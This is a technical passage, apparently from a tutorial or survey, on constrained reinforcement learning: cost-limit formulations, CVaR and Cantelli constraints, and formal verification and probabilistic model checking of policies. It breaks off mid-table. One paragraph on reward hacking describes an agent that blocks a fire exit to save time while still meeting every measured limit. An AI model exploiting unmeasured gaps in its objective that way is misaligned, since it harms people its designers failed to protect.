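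A limit of zero guarantees that the total cost is zero with probability one. If E[C] = 0, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ a) = 0 for every a > 0. This requires non-negative costs, since otherwise a negative cost in one episode could offset a violation in another. The limit must also be exactly zero, because a limit of 0.001 on expected cost still allows a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a million.

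But a limit of zero is often unattainable. The robot can rule out intrusions only by always taking the long route, which breaks the battery limit, so no policy meets both limits. The same problem arises in any model where every available action carries some risk of harm, however slight.

### Limits on probability, on every episode and on every step

Designers can limit something other than expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations, including most of those below. Solving and checking a formulation depends on whether it can be reduced to a sum of per-step costs, and on what the state must contain to make that possible.

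| Limit | Condition | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ d | nothing beyond the CMDP |
| Probability of any unsafe state | Pr(some s_t is unsafe) ≤ δ | a flag in the state |
| Probability of exceeding a budget | Pr(C > d) ≤ ε | accumulated cost in the state |
| Every episode | Pr(C ≤ d) = 1 | accumulated cost in the state, and a limit of zero |
| Every step, on average | E[C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ_t for every t | the time step in the state, and one limit per step |
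| Every step, with certainty | Pr(C(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t | a limit of zero on steps that cost more than ξ |
| CVaR | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | accumulated cost in the state, and a search over one extra number |

The flag is the one that charges only for the first violation. It isn't enough for a budget, because whether the next unit of cost breaks the budget depends on how much the episode has already used. The remedy is to keep a running total y:

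y_{t+1} = y_t + C(s_t, a_t), with y_0 = 0

The state becomes the pair (s, y), and the step at which y first exceeds d incurs a new cost of 1. The expected value of this new cost is Pr(C > d), so a limit on the probability is again an ordinary limit on expected cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions 2011 work by Xu and Mannor that tracks accumulated reward for a similar purpose. Adding battery use to the robot's state increases the number of states from seven to 16. If costs can take many different values, the number of states can grow enormously, which is one reason probability limits are computationally hard.

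A limit on every episode uses the same state and sets ε to zero. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a slightly stronger requirement, that the running total stay within the budget at every moment. The two are equivalent when costs are non-negative, because the total never falls. They can differ when some costs are negative, as when a car refuels. The car's net fuel use over the whole journey may be within the tank's capacity even though it ran out of fuel halfway.

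McMahan and Zhu show that a policy without access to the running total of costs may have to give up almost all of its reward, because it must either act as if little of the budget is left or risk exceeding it. A policy with access to the total needs no randomness, whereas a limit on expected cost may require it. But finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every large problem, although theirs is efficient when the costs can be written with only a few digits.

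A small cut to an every-episode budget can also make it impossible to meet all the limits. Lowering the robot's budget from 2 to 1.9 would forbid a second long route, and the robot would then exceed its intrusion limit whatever it did. The same cut to its expected battery limit would not affect policies A, B or C.

A limit on every episode can allow more intrusions on average than a limit on expected cost. If the limit of 0.15 applied to every episode, it would forbid intrusions altogether, and the smallest limit that permits any is 1. A robot that takes the short route until it disturbs somebody, and the long route from then on, stays within a limit of 1 in every episode. On average it takes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 short routes and causes 0.271 intrusions, which is well above the expected limit of 0.15 and more than policy A, B or C causes.

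Limits on each step suit harm that depends on a single moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples such as the torque in a robot's joints, which can damage the hardware beyond repair if it exceeds the maximum even once. A limit that must hold with certainty at each step needs no memory, but it doesn't restrict how much cost accumulates over many steps. For example, a maximum of one battery unit per trip allows three long routes.

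The averaged version is weaker than it looks, because it limits each step separately and does not restrict how the steps are combined. Suppose the expected number of intrusions must be at most 0.05 on each trip. Policies B and C both comply, since each takes the short route with probability 0.5 on every trip, while policy A fails on its first trip. Policy C complies even though it strands the robot in half of its episodes.

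### Training with the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL trains neural networks under the every-episode limit. The network receives the remaining budget z = d − y as an extra input, scaled to start at 1, and a large penalty replaces the usual score at every step where z is below zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, the optimal policy of the new problem is also optimal under the every-episode limit, provided its expected score is finite. Training needs a finite penalty, so this result applies only as the penalty grows toward infinity.

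In the simpler pendulum task, Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions sometimes exceeded it. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one. The evidence is 100 test episodes for each of five training runs. If each episode had a 0.5% chance of a violation, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 500. In a harder robot navigation task, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

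Without the extra input, the network left much of the budget unused in the double pendulum task and did the task worse, as McMahan and Zhu's argument would predict. In the simpler task, removing the input made little difference, because all episodes started from nearly the same position and the budget ran down in nearly the same way each time.

### Conditional value at risk

A limit on Pr(C > d) ignores how far the bad episodes exceed d. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes the size of the excess into account by averaging the cost over the worst fraction α of episodes:

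CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the smallest value for which at least a fraction u of episodes have a total at or below it. The formula gives the ordinary mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst possible total as α shrinks toward 0. Some papers label the same quantity by 1 − α, so 0.9 and 0.1 can both refer to the worst tenth of episodes.

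With α = 0.25, policy A's battery use has a CVaR of 2, because more than a quarter of its episodes use two units and none uses three. Policy B uses three units in an eighth of its episodes, so half of its worst quarter uses three and the other half uses two, which gives a CVaR of 2.5. Policy C has a CVaR of 3. Only policy A would therefore meet a CVaR limit of 2.

If CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, then the mean cost is at most d and the probability of exceeding d is at most α. But fewer policies meet this limit than meet the same limit on the mean. If the robot's intrusion limit of 0.15 applied to the mean over the worst tenth of episodes instead of over all of them, x could be at most 0.15, far below the 1 that the battery limit requires. A designer who switches to CVaR usually has to choose a new limit too.

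CVaR is not a sum of costs per step, even after the running total joins the state. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that such risk measures usually need special algorithms for this reason. An equivalent formula suggests one way to proceed:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α }

For a fixed η, the expected excess over η is an ordinary expected cost incurred at the last step, when y is known. The designer can solve the constrained problem for different values of η and keep the best result. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) develops learning algorithms for both probability and CVaR limits.

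### A bound from the mean and the variance

Markov's inequality uses only the mean, so it can't tell policies A, B and C apart. *Cantelli's inequality* also uses the variance σ². For a total cost with mean μ and any λ > 0,

Pr(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

The variance of battery use is 0.25 for policy A, 0.75 for policy B and 2.25 for policy C. Using three units means exceeding the mean by λ = 1.5, so the bounds on the probability of this are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The true probabilities are 0, 0.125 and 0.5, so policy C attains this bound as well.

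Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the inequality into a training constraint. They want Pr(C > d) ≤ ε. Setting λ = d − μ and requiring the bound to be at most ε gives

(1/ε − 1) · σ² ≤ (d − μ)², together with μ ≤ d

Any policy that satisfies both conditions also satisfies the probability limit, whatever the shape of the cost distribution. The converse is false, so the method can reject policies that satisfy the limit.

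Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, needs the average of C² to estimate the variance. Without discounting, C² is the sum over steps of c_t² + 2y_t c_t, where c_t is the cost of step t and y_t is the total cost before that step. C² therefore becomes additive once the state includes the running total. The variance also subtracts μ², which is not additive, and Canary handles the whole constraint by extending CPO's local approximations. Tangri and Calliess bound how far one update can violate the constraint, assuming that the estimates used in the update are exact.

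The practical reason for using the mean and variance is that direct estimates of the tail are noisy. With ε = 0.02, only about two episodes in a batch of 100 provide information about the worst 2%, whereas every episode with a non-zero cost contributes to the mean and variance. This advantage depends on most episodes having a non-zero cost, as they do when the cost is battery use. If the only cost is a rare accident, nearly all totals are zero and the advantage mostly disappears, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge.

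They tested Canary on EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot with a battery budget; PointGoal, a navigation task with hazards; and IcyLake, a small grid world. The comparison included CPO with a 0/1 cost for exceeding the budget, and CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR. The figures below are averages over the second half of training, with 30 runs per method and a target of ε = 0.02:

| Task | Method | Violation probability | Runs within 0.02 | Reward |
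|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, but it gave up a lot of reward. On EcoAnt, it earned 40% of CPO's reward, and its violation probability was a tenth of the allowed level. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO stayed within the limit as often as Canary did.

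In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run ended slightly outside the Cantelli constraint. The policies still mostly met the probability limit, but the inequality no longer guaranteed it, so the evidence for their safety is the measured violation rates. Some earlier methods instead assume a bell-shaped cost distribution, which for EcoAnt would give violation probabilities around one in a billion, about two million times too low.

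*SteinGate* (2026), another recent method, limits the expected value of a smooth function of the total cost, which the designer can shape to give large totals more weight. *BCPPO* keeps the limit on expected cost and adds a penalty where several trained networks disagree in their predictions of future cost. It does not treat this disagreement as the probability of a bad episode, so the penalty provides no guarantee about the tail of the cost distribution.

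### How large the tail is in practice

Tetteh and Fleming measured the mean cost and the CVaR of trained policies, computing CVaR from the worst 10% of 100 test episodes. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, policies trained with CPO had a mean cost of 19, below the limit of 25, but a CVaR of 139. They also earned little reward. Three other algorithms earned about nine times as much, but their mean costs were around 50, above the limit. These results are averages over only three training runs per algorithm.

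Neither tightening the limit nor training on the tail helped on PointGoal1, where reward collapsed and the CVaR stayed above about 130. On simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the CVaR below 25 without losing the reward. One was ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower limit on expected cost, though Tetteh and Fleming tried it with only a single run per setting. They suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. This fits their eight tasks, but all the successes were in locomotion and all the failures in navigation, so another difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

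### When an average is the right thing to limit

Limits on expected cost have stayed popular partly because they are convenient. Averages add up, so a reward minus a fixed multiple of a cost is another reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that linear programming can find the best policy when the model is finite and known. They also argue that in many applications it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over single states and actions.

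For some costs, the average is what matters to the designer. Over 10,000 independent episodes, policy C uses about 15,000 battery units, with a standard deviation of 150, so a company that pays for the electricity has no reason to prefer policy A. The same is true of wear on tyres or motors, provided the wear accumulates gradually and maintenance can wait until it reaches a known level.

The situation is different if the battery holds only two units. A robot stranded today can't use the charge it will have left over tomorrow. The cost function and the number 2 are the same in both cases, but here 2 is a physical capacity rather than a target for average consumption. A physical capacity calls for a limit on the cost of every episode, or at least on the probability that an episode exceeds the capacity.

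Limiting an expected total is even harder to defend when the harm is rare and catastrophic, because many harmless episodes can offset a disaster in the average without undoing it. This problem comes from what the designer chooses to add up. If the designer instead assigns a fixed cost once to each episode in which a catastrophe occurs, and no cost to other episodes, a limit on expected cost restricts the probability of catastrophe.

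The probability is still difficult to know. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that probability and CVaR limits depend on credible probability estimates. If a policy causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 episodes, then 1,000 test episodes will almost certainly contain none. A policy can therefore break even a well-chosen limit without anyone noticing, unless there is a model from which to calculate the probability.

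## Why do a separate reward and separate safety costs suit formal verification?

Formal verification requires both a model and a claim that is either true or false, and each cost limit in a CMDP is such a claim. For example, "at most 0.15 intrusions per episode on average" is true of policy A and false of a robot that always takes the short route. "A high reward" can't be verified until someone specifies a threshold. "The highest reward of any feasible policy" is true or false, but proving it requires a comparison with every other feasible policy.

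Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about deep learning. Many developers add a requirement to the training objective as a penalty with a fixed weight. The weight replaces the limit, so the trained model can't be checked against a stated level of harm. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this also weakens accountability. Raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement, but lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone openly agreeing to it.

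The definition of a CMDP includes a threshold for every cost but none for the reward, because more reward is always better. A designer could still add one, such as "a reward of at least 20". It would be as precise as any cost limit, and a verifier could check it in the same way.

### Checking a policy without finding the best one

Whether a policy meets its limits doesn't depend on whether a better policy exists, so a verifier can check it without considering any other. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which is obtaining a sound safety guarantee for a given policy, from synthesis, which is finding a safe policy that also earns a nearly optimal reward.

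Finding a policy can be much harder than checking one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, includes a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random) meets the limits. The proof turns a route puzzle into a CMDP whose states are towns and whose actions are one-way roads. The puzzle is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The traveller earns 1 on each departure from the home town. The discounted total depends on how many steps a round trip takes, so limits on that total can require a trip through all the towns. Finding such a trip is famously hard, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it once. The contrast is smaller for policies that may choose at random, since linear programming can usually find a feasible one efficiently.

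A safety proof can cover policies that perform badly. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, a learning method that keeps a cautious fallback policy in reserve. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes that action and then follows the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, SOOPER switches to the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every training episode meets the expected-cost limit with high probability. The proof doesn't require the policy being learned to earn a good reward, because safety comes from the fallback and the switching rule.

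Designers can usually accept a reward slightly below the best. A robot that takes the short route once and the long route twice earns 22 instead of 24, a loss that may hardly matter to the warehouse. Ma and colleagues also accept approximately optimal rewards but want verified safety. Their example is a car rewarded for arriving quickly, with a safety constraint meant to prevent fatal accidents. Safety is treated more strictly here because of the designer's priorities, not the mathematics of CMDPs. If a cost represents an electricity bill, going 1% over the limit matters about as much as losing a little reward. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may suit a preference better.

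The claim can also use a different cost limit from the one used in training. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) points out that a training limit must be loose enough to allow exploration but strict enough to make the final policy safe. A designer who keeps the cost separate can train with a looser limit and then verify the final policy against a stricter one.

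### Several verdicts and a fixed number of steps

Each cost limit gets its own verdict, so the designer can tell which requirement a policy fails.

The verdicts may also depend on different parts of the model. Policy A's routes never use more than two battery units, so proving this requires no estimate of how often people get in the way. The verdict on intrusions depends entirely on that estimate. However, separate limits don't restrict how often two kinds of harm occur in the same episode, so a designer who worries about the combination has to give it its own cost.

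The horizon determines how many steps the verifier has to check. On each trip, the delivery robot can take the long route, take the short route without incident, or take the short route and disturb somebody. Three trips therefore give 27 possible sequences, few enough to list, but an episode of 1,000 steps has far too many. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that avoid listing sequences by calculating a set containing every state the system could reach. These sets also include some states it can't reach, and the methods become less precise as this excess grows with the number of steps.

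A fixed end to the episode also makes some requirements testable. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that no finite recording can fully show whether a system meets a requirement about unlimited time. If a robot must always return to its charger eventually, a recording in which it hasn't yet returned doesn't show whether it will. If it must return within 50 steps, a recording of those steps shows whether it did. However, the guarantee ends with the episode, so a proof about three deliveries doesn't cover a fourth, even if the robot keeps working.

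### From the tuple to a verification problem

Marzari and colleagues give a navigation example with a fixed policy, known dynamics, a set of starting states and a set of collision states. The verifier has to prove that no trajectory from any of the starting states ever reaches a collision. Each of these ingredients has a counterpart in a CMDP:

| Part of the CMDP | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|
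| States S | describes the situations that the claim covers |
| Starting distribution ρ | begins the analysis here, using the exact probabilities for an average, or only the set of possible starting states for a claim about every trajectory |
| Actions A | replaces the free choice of action with the fixed policy π |
| Transition function P | works out what can follow each action, and how likely it is |
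| Cost function C_i | takes from it the quantity or event that property i is about |
| Cost limit d_i | compares the result with this threshold |
| Horizon H | stops after this many steps |
| Reward R | ignores it when checking safety |

The safety check doesn't use R, so changing the reward doesn't invalidate a proof about an existing policy. If the reward for a short route rises from 10 to 12, policy A still causes the same number of intrusions. But retraining with the new reward may produce a different policy, which would need its own proof.

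A change in the start-state distribution ρ can invalidate a proof that a policy is safe. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example with a left-hand and a right-hand state, in which leaving the left-hand state counts against the constraint. By its formula, a policy that stays on the left with probability 2/3 meets the limit if 75% of episodes start there, but not if 90% do, even with the same dynamics.

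### What a single blended reward conceals

Suppose the designer drops the intrusion limit and subtracts 40 from the reward for each intrusion. The expected blended score is

J_R − 40 · J_C1 = 18 + 4x − 40 · 0.1x = 18

where x is again the expected number of short routes. The score is the same for every policy:

| | Policy A | Always short |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 24 | 30 |
| Expected intrusions | 0.15 | 0.3 |
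| Blended score | 18 | 18 |
| Meets both limits | yes | no |

A proof that a policy scores 18 would therefore provide no information about its safety.

Changing the penalty doesn't help. Below 40, always going short has the highest score, and above 40, always going long does, but neither policy is feasible. Adding a penalty for battery use moves this threshold, but the score is still linear in x, so no combination of fixed penalties gives the highest score only to feasible policies.

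The penalty of 40 is the correct Lagrange multiplier for the intrusion limit, so the best feasible policy is among the highest scorers. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that even with the right multipliers, policies other than a CMDP's solution may also maximise the blended reward, and some of them may break the limits.

A large penalty can also fail to prevent unsafe behavior. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent loses 100 for a collision. It may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if its learned estimate of future reward is wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Separate costs don't prevent errors in learned estimates, but they let someone check afterwards how often the agent collides.

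### Safety through inaction

The reward still matters, because a policy that does nothing can satisfy many safety requirements. The delivery robot could have a third action, waiting at the depot, which earns no reward, disturbs nobody and uses no battery. A robot that always waits would meet both limits with the largest possible margin but deliver no parcels.

Training sometimes produces policies that are safe but useless. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, compares the method with fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task for a simulated four-legged robot. Policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 earned a high reward at a very high cost, while those trained with a weight of 5 kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. A verifier that checked only the cost would favour the useless policies. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with drones that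 qualified as safe largely because they stayed in place.

Even a requirement to do something may have a trivial solution. Manganaris and colleagues consider a robot that must keep returning to its charging station. If it has no other goal, its best policy is to stay there permanently. They suggest adding a second objective, such as a reward for collecting and organising objects, to give the robot a reason to leave.

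A safety verdict should therefore come with the policy's reward, preferably next to the reward for doing nothing. Estimating the reward from test episodes is often good enough, because a small error rarely matters. If a minimum level of performance is essential, the designer can make it a separate claim. For example, policy A would meet a minimum reward of 20, but the robot that always waits would not.

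SOOPER addresses inaction during training. Each simulated episode ends when the fallback would have to take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that point. The learner can do better only by finding safe behaviour that earns more.

### Can a penalty replace a limit?

Ramirez and colleagues prove that the solution of a convex constrained problem also solves a version with weighted penalties in place of the constraints, provided the weights are right. (Roughly, a problem is convex if any mix of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and scores no worse than the same mix of their scores.) But training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and the right weights are rarely known in advance.

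Another approach is to add the accumulated cost to the state, as Sauté RL does, and penalise the policy when it breaks the constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that such penalties can represent limits on expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget and on CVaR. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that one such method penalises the whole accumulated cost in the single step that breaks the limit, which creates a jump in the reward that a network has difficulty approximating.

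The extra information seems to be necessary in general. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a class of problems that includes CMDPs can't be expressed with a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

Finding the right weight can also take a lot of work. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, reached the target at 15 of 20 adjustment speeds. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight, so the experiment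 shows only that the Lagrangian method is easier to tune.

A verifier can check a cost limit on any policy, however it was trained. A designer can therefore train with penalties and still specify the limits that the finished policy must meet. The argument for separate costs is thus more about the specification than the training algorithm.

### Averages and individual trajectories

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a limit on expected cost is weaker than many verification properties, which must hold on every trajectory. Ma and colleagues argue that a requirement to stay safe throughout an episode isn't a sum of costs, so CMDP methods can handle it only by replacing it with one.

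For a finite horizon without discounting, a cost incurred only at the first violation is an exact substitute, with a limit of zero if no violation is acceptable. The objection therefore applies to ordinary limits on expected total cost, but not to every limit a CMDP can express.

An average also requires a different kind of counterexample. One trajectory with three long routes is enough to refute the claim that policy B never uses more than two battery units, but refuting a claim about expected intrusions takes a group of trajectories whose costs, weighted by their probabilities, add up to more than the limit. For the robot that always goes short, two trajectories are enough. The trajectory with an intrusion on only the first trip has probability 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.081, and so does the one with an intrusion on only the second. Together they contribute 0.162 to the average, which exceeds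 the limit of 0.15. In a realistic model the group may be much larger, which makes it less useful for finding out what went wrong.

A low average cost doesn't guarantee that a policy will do well in formal verification. He et al. ranked navigation policies by average cost and by how often they could prove that each policy's possible actions stayed within safety margins despite sensor noise. The two rankings differed. The average came from episodes the robot had driven, whereas the proof had to cover every sensor reading within the assumed error.

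### A model that may be wrong

A CMDP includes a transition function P, but writing a task as a CMDP doesn't make P accurate. Vignola and colleagues write the expected cost as J_c(π, f), which makes its dependence on the dynamics f explicit. Because of this dependence, a proof for one f may not hold for another.

Policy A is exactly at its intrusion limit. If the true probability of an intrusion on the short route is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the policy causes 0.165 intrusions on average and is no longer feasible. The robot that takes the short route once and the long route twice remains feasible as long as this probability is at most 0.15. It gives up two points of reward in exchange for a margin against errors in the model.

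Wendl and colleagues don't assume that the dynamics are known, but their proof requires normally distributed random disturbances, known bounds on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change, and a fallback policy that is already safe. Marzari and colleagues list environment uncertainty as an open problem, including whether a guarantee should cover a single environment or a set of them.

This objection applies to any proof about a system and its surroundings, so it isn't a reason to go back to a blended reward. Separate costs can limit the effects of an error, since policy A's battery verdict holds even if the intrusion probability is wrong, but they can't make the intrusion verdict more reliable.

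### A cost that may be wrong

If the safety cost is badly chosen, a proof about it verifies the wrong property. Manganaris and colleagues observe that complete and correct specifications become harder to write as systems become harder to model, and robots are hard to model because they move continuously, react in real time, and act on incomplete information in an unpredictable world.

Wendl and colleagues claim that separating the objective from safety prevents *reward hacking*, in which an agent causes harm by exploiting its reward function. This holds only for harms that the costs measure. If nobody has defined a cost for blocking a fire exit, a robot can block one to save time and still meet every limit.

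Separate costs do make such mistakes easier to correct. Once somebody notices the fire exit, the designer can add a third cost and check the existing policy against it. The earlier results still hold, and the policy needs retraining only if it fails the new check. With a blended reward, the designer would have to choose another penalty weight and train again.

### Which parts of the argument depend on the limit

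In any CMDP, a given policy either meets each cost limit or doesn't, and the verifier can check this without knowing the best policy. If there are several limits, it can always give a separate verdict on each. The bound on the number of steps requires a finite horizon, and accepting less reward but not more cost makes sense only if the costs represent real requirements.

The information a verifier needs about the probabilities depends on the kind of limit. For a limit on expected cost, or on the probability of exceeding a budget, it needs exact values or reliable bounds. For a limit that must hold in every episode, it needs only the set of possible transitions. Policy B breaks such a limit on battery use even if its coin hardly ever comes up "long", and policy A meets it however biased its coin is.

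## How are cost limits checked exactly in a finite, known model?

If a model has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a program can determine whether a given policy meets the cost limits, whether any policy does, and, if so, which of those policies earns the most. This is done by *probabilistic model checking*, which computes probabilities and expected values from the model instead of estimating them from test episodes. Two widely used programs for this are PRISM, whose modelling language has become a standard, and the newer Storm. A model checker can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the checker ran out of time or memory (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020).

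### Checking one policy

Fixing the policy removes every choice from the model. What remains is a *Markov chain*, a process in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states:

P^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here Σ_a means adding over all actions. Policy A takes the short route on the first trip, chooses either route with equal probability on the second, and takes the long route on the third. From state (1, 0), its chain moves to (2, 1) with probability 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 and to (2, 0) with probability 0.95. The chain can't reach (3, 1), because the last trip never goes through the human zone.

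The expected cost comes from working backwards from the end of the episode. Let V_t(s) be the expected cost of kind i from step t onward, for an agent that is in state s at that step. Then

V_H(s) = 0

V_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a | s) · [ C_i(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) ]

After H rounds, averaging V_0 over the starting states gives J_Ci(π). For policy A's intrusions, V_2 is 0, V_1 is 0.05 and V_0 is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. For its battery use, V_2 is 1, and V_1 and V_0 are both 1.5.

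The recursion does more work when the policy reacts to what happens. Suppose the robot takes the short route except straight after an intrusion. Its expected number of intrusions from each step onward depends on how the last trip went:

| Step | After a trip without intrusion | After an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| V_3 | 0 | 0 |
| V_2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| V_1 | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.19 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
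| V_0 | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.281 | – |

This policy breaks the intrusion limit of 0.15. A second run of the recursion, with battery use as the cost, gives 0.19, well within the limit of 2.

Each round processes every transition of the chain once, so the work grows in proportion to the horizon, the number of transitions and the number of costs. The recursion also gives the expected cost from every possible starting state. If the starting distribution changes, the verifier only has to take a new average of these expected costs.

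### Step-bounded properties

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) is a formal language for limits on probabilities. A PCTL property has the form P_{≤p}(ψ), where ψ describes a set of trajectories and p is the limit. (The comparison can also be <, ≥ or >.) The description ψ often uses the operator F, for "finally", or U, for "until". If "intrusion" labels the states with z = 1, the claim that the robot disturbs somebody during its three trips with probability at most 0.15 is

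P_{≤0.15}( F^{≤3} intrusion )

To check a step-bounded property, the model checker again works backwards. It assigns 1 to every target state and 0 to every other state. Then it repeatedly replaces the value of each non-target state with the average value of its successors, weighted by the transition probabilities. After k rounds, each state's value is the probability of reaching a target within k steps. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) gives this procedure for models with choices, where each round also picks the action with the highest or lowest average.

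For policy A, the probability of an intrusion is 0 with one trip left, 0.05 with two left and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.145 with three left, so the property holds. Keeping the probability at 1 in the target states has the same effect as using a flag to count only the first violation.

The until operator combines a goal with something to avoid on the way. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses it for a taxi that must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel:

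P_{≥1}( ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 )

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". An until property may carry a step bound too.

Basic PCTL can limit probabilities but not expected totals, so PRISM and Storm add an operator, R, for expected totals. For example, R{"battery"}<=2 [ F "done" ] limits the expected battery use up to the end of the episode to at most 2. Model checkers usually call these quantities rewards, even when they represent harm.

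The result also depends on whether the policy is fixed when the check starts. If the model still contains choices, a property is normally considered true only if it holds for every policy. The robot's intrusion property is then false, because always going short has a violation probability of 0.271. A tool can also compute the lowest violation probability over all policies, which is 0 here. Neither number measures policy A's violation probability.

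In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) use a children's board game to show the difference between checking a fixed policy and optimizing over all policies. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.631. They fixed that policy, built its Markov chain and found that it picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.773. The highest probability of doing so under any policy is 0.912.

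### Rounding and precision

Policy A is exactly at its intrusion limit, so a tiny numerical error can reverse the result of the check. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.05 gives 0.15000000000000002, and a program that compares this with 0.15 will report a violation. Hensel and colleagues offer exact arithmetic with fractions as an option in Storm. A simpler precaution is to leave a margin, as Gross does by lowering each required probability by 0.0001 to allow for Storm's numerical error.

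With a finite horizon, rounding is the only source of error, because the recursion ends after H rounds. With an infinite horizon, the usual method repeats the rounds until the values hardly change, and it may stop too early. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting of the model checker Storm from one millionth to 0.1, they got a winning probability of 0.582 instead of 0.631. Hensel and colleagues call such standard methods unsound, strictly speaking, and Storm includes variants that avoid the problem.

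### Checking a neural network one state at a time

The policy can be as complex as a neural network, because running the network in each state gives the action probabilities the model checker needs. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) run the network in the initial state and keep every action to which it gives a positive probability. They add the states those actions can lead to and repeat the process until no new states appear. They then weight the transitions by the network's action probabilities and pass the resulting chain to the model checker Storm.

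In a small worked example, a policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, and going down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves to B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42.

Gross and Spieker trained policies with PPO for simplified versions of two Atari games and for a grid world called Avoidance, where the agent has to dodge two moving obstacles. They compared their method with an older shortcut, which follows only the network's most likely action in each state, and with a check of the whole model that ignores the network. Each entry gives the probability, the number of states and the total time:

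| Task and event | Most likely action only | Actual policy | Whole model, no network |
|---|---|---|---|
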